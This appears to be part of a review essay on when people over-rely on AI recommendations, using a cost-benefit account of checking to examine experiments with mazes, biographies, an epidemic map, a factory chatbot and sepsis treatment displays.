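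Many experiments do not report task difficulty. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers often ignore it when they measure reliance, even though people without expertise tend to rely more on AI as tasks become more complex. In the review of healthcare studies by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, eight studies considered difficulty when selecting cases and three asked participants about it. One study found that people considered the AI less useful in harder cases, while two found the opposite.

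According to *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), people may ignore explanations and even recommendations in clear-cut cases, such as a university applicant with exceptionally good grades. They use explanations more when the facts conflict. Two experiments on university admissions could therefore disagree just because one used more borderline applicants. Only one study in the survey reported how clear-cut its cases were.

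### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that overreliance is partly a choice. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. Accepting it unchecked takes the least effort but leads to mistakes when the AI is wrong. In their account, people weigh the effort of each option against its benefits, though not necessarily consciously, so an explanation reduces overreliance if it makes checking much easier. Many earlier explanations did not, because studying them took about as much effort as doing the task.

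A simple rule with invented numbers illustrates the idea. Suppose people check a recommendation when

*p* × *q* × *v* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *q* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *v* is the value of catching it and *c* is the cost of checking. If *p* is 0.2, *q* is 0.9 and *v* is 10, a check is worth 1.8. An explanation panel that cuts the cost of checking from 3 to 1 therefore gets people to check. A panel that cuts the cost from 3 to 2.5 does not, because checking still costs more than it is worth. Cutting the cost from 0.5 to 0.3 also changes nothing, because people would have checked anyway.

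Catching an error may also create more work. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a formal model in which a worker who detects an AI error has to redo the task. In the example, if redoing the task takes 5 units of effort, catching an error is worth only 10 − 5 = 5 and a check is worth 0.9, so the panel that cuts the effort of checking to 1 would no longer make checking worthwhile. A task that is hard to solve alone can therefore discourage people from looking for errors, even if the errors are easy to see.

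People also have to guess how often the AI is wrong. Someone who believes it errs in only 5 percent of cases would value a check at 0.45 and might skip it, even if the true rate were 20 percent. Errors people have already seen can influence this guess. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which people considered an AI system less accurate when it made its mistakes on easy decisions. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), the task was to generate diagrams, and researchers measured reliance by how much money people bid. After seeing five errors, people who rarely used AI-generated content bid less when the errors were on easy diagrams than when they were on hard ones. More frequent users showed no such difference.

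### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account with 731 online workers, who had to find which of four exits they could reach from the start of a maze. Small mazes had 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25 and large ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route to that exit highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could catch the error by following the route, without solving the maze.

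In the first experiment, half of the 340 participants worked on small and medium mazes and half on large ones. The table compares the odds of following a wrong suggestion without highlights to the odds with them. This comparison rests on the assumption that the published estimates are on a logarithmic scale, as their size suggests.

| Maze | Odds of following a wrong suggestion, without highlights compared with highlights (95% interval) |
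|---|---|
| Small | 1.2 times (0.2 to 8.8) |
| Medium | 2.5 times (0.7 to 8.0) |
| Large | 5.7 times (2.4 to 15.8) |

Highlight explanations reduced overreliance on large mazes, but the experiment does not establish the researchers' conclusion that they did so only on large mazes. Although the estimated effect increases with maze size, the intervals for small and medium mazes are wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for large mazes.

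On small mazes, there was also little overreliance to reduce. The researchers had kept a small maze only if all six people in a preliminary test solved it. Without highlights, the odds of following a wrong suggestion were about 50 times lower on small mazes than on medium ones. This is the case in the rule where people would have checked anyway.

In the second experiment, another 170 people saw the AI's route as written directions beside the maze, such as "left, up, right", instead of as highlights. Their odds of following a wrong suggestion were about five times as high as those of people who saw highlights, on both medium and large mazes. They followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no explanation. The directions contained the same route as the highlights, but people had to trace it on the maze themselves. The comparison is not fully randomised, because the researchers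 recruited these people separately and compared them with participants from the first experiment.

The third experiment made errors on large mazes more obvious. If the AI's route crossed a wall, the rest of the route turned blue. None of the 15 people who saw this display followed a wrong suggestion, but they received only about 45 in total, so the true rate of following them could still be several percent. The result shows that people reject errors they can see clearly, but designers could rarely build such a display, because a real system that could detect where its route crossed a wall would not have suggested that exit.

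In the fourth experiment, 114 people worked on large mazes and earned either 1 cent or 50 cents for each right answer. The odds of following a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high with the 1-cent bonus as with the 50-cent bonus, and about 12 times as high without highlights as with them. Highlights, which made errors easier to see, therefore had a larger effect than raising the bonus, although 50 cents is still a small sum.

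In the last experiment, 76 people chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an added explanation for fewer credits. The researchers adjusted the lower payment after each choice to measure how much people would give up for the explanation. People gave up 17 credits more for highlights on medium mazes than on small ones, and on medium mazes they gave up 19 credits more for highlights than for written directions. So they valued explanations most where, on this account, explanations save the most effort. The amounts were tiny, since 100 credits were worth 10 cents on medium mazes and 5 cents on small ones.

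Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations were unusually good. A highlighted route through the maze is a complete solution, while a feature-importance explanation only describes what influenced the model. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations improve decisions to the extent that they let people verify the recommendation, and that feature-importance explanations typically don't allow this. Mazes suit verification because they are slow to solve but quick to check.

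Even in a maze, an explanation can be wrong when the answer is right. *In Search of Verifiability* points out that if the AI's route passes through a wall, there may still be a legal route to the same exit. In the experiments, however, a route through a wall always meant that the exit was wrong, and participants could learn this from feedback in practice rounds. Outside the laboratory, people would often have to work out for themselves whether a faulty explanation meant that the recommendation was wrong.

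### Clear-cut and ambiguous biographies

Zhang and colleagues found the opposite pattern. In their experiment, 200 participants read short biographies and decided whether each described a teacher, professor, physician, surgeon or psychologist. A real model's prediction appeared above each biography, and 97 participants also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the prediction and those that counted most against it.

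Reading an ambiguous biography takes about as long as reading a clear-cut one. The researchers therefore measured difficulty by how much people without AI disagreed with each other. If *a* is the share who chose the most popular answer, the difficulty score is

*d* = 1 − (*a* − 0.2) ÷ 0.8

The score is 0 if everyone gives the same answer and 1 if the answers are spread evenly over the five professions. It is 0.2 if 84 percent choose "surgeon" and 0.6 if 52 percent do. The score doesn't depend on whether the most popular answer is correct, so a biography that misleads nearly everyone in the same way counts as easy.

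Each participant classified nine biographies alone and then 19 with the AI, which was right on 14 of the 19. Its five wrong predictions came from a pool of 14 biographies with difficulty scores from 0.10 to 0.66. The researchers had selected this pool because most people in a preliminary study disagreed with the AI about those biographies, so a participant who agreed with a wrong prediction was less likely to have made the same mistake independently.

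People followed wrong predictions more often as the biographies became more ambiguous, and the increase was steeper with highlights. The reported estimates imply that for the clearest biography, the odds of following a wrong prediction were about 2.4 times as high without highlights as with them. At a difficulty score of about 0.5, highlights made no difference. For the most ambiguous biography, the odds were about 30 percent lower without them.

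The evidence for this reversal is modest. The effect of highlights changed significantly with difficulty for agreement with the AI (p = 0.039) but not for accuracy (p = 0.118). When the researchers grouped the biographies into easy, medium and hard, and compared people's answers with those of people without AI, they found no significant difference between the two displays in any group. The analysis accounted for differences between participants but, apart from difficulty, not for differences between biographies. There were only 14 biographies, so one or two unusual ones could have shaped the trend.

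Even on easy biographies, people chose the AI's wrong answers more often when they saw its predictions than when they worked without AI, whether or not they saw highlights. The highlights reduced the harm from wrong predictions but did not remove it. The researchers did not analyse cases where the AI was right, so the experiment cannot show whether highlights made people reject more correct predictions.

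### Whether the cost of checking explains both results

Separating the kinds of difficulty resolves some of the conflict between the results. A large maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one certain answer, and a highlighted route lets people check the AI's suggestion quickly. An ambiguous biography is quick to read, but more reading may not settle the person's occupation. If the text describes someone who teaches anatomy and operates on patients, highlighting "teaches" shows why the model chose "professor" but not whether "surgeon" would have been right.

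| Case | Effort to solve alone | What a check can show | Effect of highlights on overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | Low | Whether the route crosses a wall | No clear effect |
| Large maze | High | Whether the route crosses a wall | Reduction |
| Clear-cut biography | Low | Whether the profession fits the text | Reduction |
| Ambiguous biography | Low, but the answer stays uncertain | Little, because several professions fit | No reduction |

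The effort of checking alone cannot explain the results for ambiguous biographies, because they take no more effort to check than clear-cut ones. The two kinds differ in *q*, the chance that a check reveals the error. If *q* falls from 0.9 to 0.3 in the earlier example, the value of a check falls from 1.8 to 0.6. A person would then skip a check that took 1 unit of effort, and those who did check would still miss most errors. Zhang and colleagues give a similar explanation, that people who are unsure of the answer have nothing to compare the AI's reasons with.

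The result for clear-cut biographies is harder to explain. Like small mazes, these biographies take little effort to solve or check, so highlights should have made little difference, and Zhang and colleagues expected none. Participants may not have cared enough to check even short texts, since each right answer earned them one penny. If catching an error is worth 2 instead of 10, a check is worth 0.36, so reducing the effort it takes from 0.5 to 0.3 would make checking worthwhile. But participants in the first maze experiment earned no bonus and still caught most errors on small mazes. Some said they enjoyed the mazes, which may have motivated them enough without a bonus.

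The account can fit both experiments, but only by assuming values that nobody measured. It would be more convincing if it predicted a new result. An experiment could use long and short biographies, with clear-cut and ambiguous ones of each length, to separate the effort of finding the answer from how certain the answer is. If the account is right, highlighting the decisive sentence should help most with long, clear-cut biographies.

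The argument diagrams described earlier offer some support, because they helped people catch errors in logic puzzles, where each step was easy to check, but not in visual puzzles. *Cognitive Load and Reliance on AI Recommendations*, a trial registered by Cao (2026), will test how task difficulty changes people's responses to correct and incorrect AI advice. It will include about 600 people in China and the United States, but it will not compare displays.

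### Suggestions on a map

People may also use AI more on hard tasks because it takes them longer to find anything useful on their own. *Guided By AI* (Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley, 2024) studied this with a map of a fictional city during an epidemic. The map showed 2,000 social media posts as dots, and participants had up to ten minutes to find and mark posts about illness. Pointing at a dot opened the full text. Once a participant had marked three posts, the system began suggesting ten others at a time and updated the suggestions after each choice.

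The analysis covered 392 people, including 85 who worked without AI. The AI suggestions appeared as plain dots or as labels with a confidence score, the most influential word, or both. In the easy version of the task, about 36 percent of the posts were about illness, compared with 9 percent in the hard version. People without AI marked a median of 70 posts in the easy version and 50 in the hard one.

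| | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion use | 50% | 57% |
| Irrelevant posts among accepted suggestions | 1.5% | 3.0% |

Both differences were significant, although the difference in suggestion use was small. People used suggestions more in the hard version even though the AI was less accurate there. This could be sensible, because a dot chosen at random was relevant only 9 percent of the time, so even a less accurate system could save a lot of searching. The measure of use included cases where people marked a suggested post as irrelevant, so it does not measure how often they agreed with the AI.

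Ha and colleagues interpret the rise in irrelevant posts as greater overreliance, but their experiment does not show that the hard version made people less critical. They measured irrelevant posts as a share of the suggestions people accepted, not of the irrelevant suggestions people saw. Suppose 10 percent of suggestions are irrelevant in the easy version and 20 percent in the hard one, and people in both accept every relevant suggestion and one in eight irrelevant ones. The share of irrelevant posts among accepted suggestions would then rise from 1.4 to 3.0 percent, although people were equally careful.

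The form of the suggestions had no significant effect on use, overreliance or trust in either version. This fits the cost-benefit account, because people could check a suggestion by pointing at it and reading a short post, and a keyword or confidence score could hardly make that easier. However, only about 38 users per version saw each form, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

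People used the system more on hard tasks but did not trust it more. About 71 percent of participants agreed that they had trusted it, and trust was slightly lower in the hard version. Similarly, people in the cube-puzzle experiment looked longer at the AI's suggestions in hard puzzles but did not agree with them more.

### A chatbot and a dashboard at three levels of complexity

A display can also suit simple tasks better than complex ones. Figliè and colleagues compared a chatbot with a dashboard of charts and filters by having 134 managers from manufacturing and related industries answer questions about a simulated factory. Both displays gave access to the same data on machines, alarms and maintenance. Each manager used one display for three tasks, each requiring more pieces of information than the last. The simplest task was to find the day with the lowest consumption.

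| Task | Score, chatbot | Score, dashboard | Time, chatbot | Time, dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 93% | 86% | 81 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Intermediate | 87% | 83% | 209 seconds | 181 seconds |
| Complex | 47% | 50% | 380 seconds | 339 seconds |

*Scores are shares of the maximum possible points, as estimated by the researchers' statistical models.*

On the simple task, participants were clearly faster with the chatbot than with the dashboard, and the chatbot probably led to better answers. On the other two tasks, the differences in score and time were small enough to be due to chance. The chatbot's advantage was significantly smaller on the complex task than on the simple one, but the experiment does not show that the dashboard was better for complex work.

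Managers also found the work less demanding with the chatbot, but this advantage was less than half as large on the complex task as on the simple one. The researchers' estimates still show a clear difference on the complex task, although they write in their discussion that the advantage disappeared.

Figliè and colleagues suggest that a chatbot saves people the effort of searching, while a dashboard makes it easier to compare and check several pieces of information. Chatbot users have to remember earlier answers or scroll back to them. This would fit the idea that checking becomes more important as tasks become more complex. But all the managers did the tasks in the same order, because the later tasks built on the earlier ones. Dashboard users may simply have become more familiar with the charts, and the effect of this practice can't be separated from the effect of complexity.

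The experiment also provides little evidence about reliance. Only the chatbot used AI, and the researchers did not record how often people accepted its right and wrong answers. Managers were about equally willing to act on information from either display alone. If they could first verify the information with another tool, they were more willing to act on the chatbot's than on the dashboard's. The chatbot took less effort to use, but this had evidently not convinced them that checking was unnecessary.

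### Displays that make a case feel harder

Reading and judging an AI recommendation is extra work, although designers usually hope that AI will make decisions easier. Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) observed this in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, where 24 intensive-care clinicians thought aloud as they treated four simulated cases based on real patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. For each patient, they decided whether to start, increase, reduce or stop fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure.

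The clinicians treated the first patient without AI. For the second, they saw a written recommendation. For the third, they also saw a chart of the five measurements that had contributed most to how the model classified the patient. For the fourth, they saw the recommendation and, instead of that chart, one that ranked five possible treatments and showed how often clinicians had chosen each for similar patients.

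After each decision, the clinicians rated how challenging the case was on a seven-point scale. They rated cases with the chart of treatments 1.1 points harder than those without AI, a significant difference. They rated cases with the chart of measurements 0.8 points harder, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The patients appeared in random order, so differences between them are unlikely to explain the result. But the displays always appeared in the same order, so later cases may have felt harder because the clinicians were tired.

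The clinicians' comments suggest another explanation. One clinician assumed that the recommendation depended on the pressure in a vein near the heart, but the chart pointed to a blood test for kidney function, and the clinician then spent extra effort trying to work out where the recommendation came from. The researchers had also selected cases in which the AI's recommendation differed from what most clinicians had done for similar patients, so the recommendations often gave participants a reason to doubt themselves. Recommendations that mostly matched users' own decisions might not make cases feel harder.

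If people rely on AI more when a case feels hard, such displays could increase reliance. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Parkes in which people relied more on a decision aid when they found the task harder, but not when it was objectively more complex. But the intensive-care clinicians chose the treatment the AI recommended about 42 percent of the time with every AI display, compared with 33 percent when they could not see the recommendation, a difference of about two decisions out of the 24 made with each display. The charts raised the clinicians' self-reported confidence in their choices, and the chart of measurements also raised their ratings of the AI's usefulness.

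Although the totals were similar, the clinicians used the advice in different ways. Seven ignored it in every case, and two followed at least part of it every time. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and tended to accept when they were unsure. The other 12 often took only part of the advice, for example giving the recommended fluids but not the drug, or waiting a few hours before starting the drug. A measure that counts only full agreement would miss much of this influence.

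Sivaraman and colleagues could not say whether the recommendations improved treatment, because nobody knows which treatment was best for these patients. Clinicians with AI agreed with the choice most senior doctors made unaided 50 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent for clinicians without AI. This difference was not statistically significant, and it does not show that decisions made with AI were worse.

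The charts also lacked evidence that many clinicians would have used to check the advice. Eleven said they would want to gather more information at the bedside, for example by raising the patient's legs to see how the body would respond to more fluid, or by using ultrasound. One said they would use this approach to settle a disagreement with the AI about how much fluid to give.
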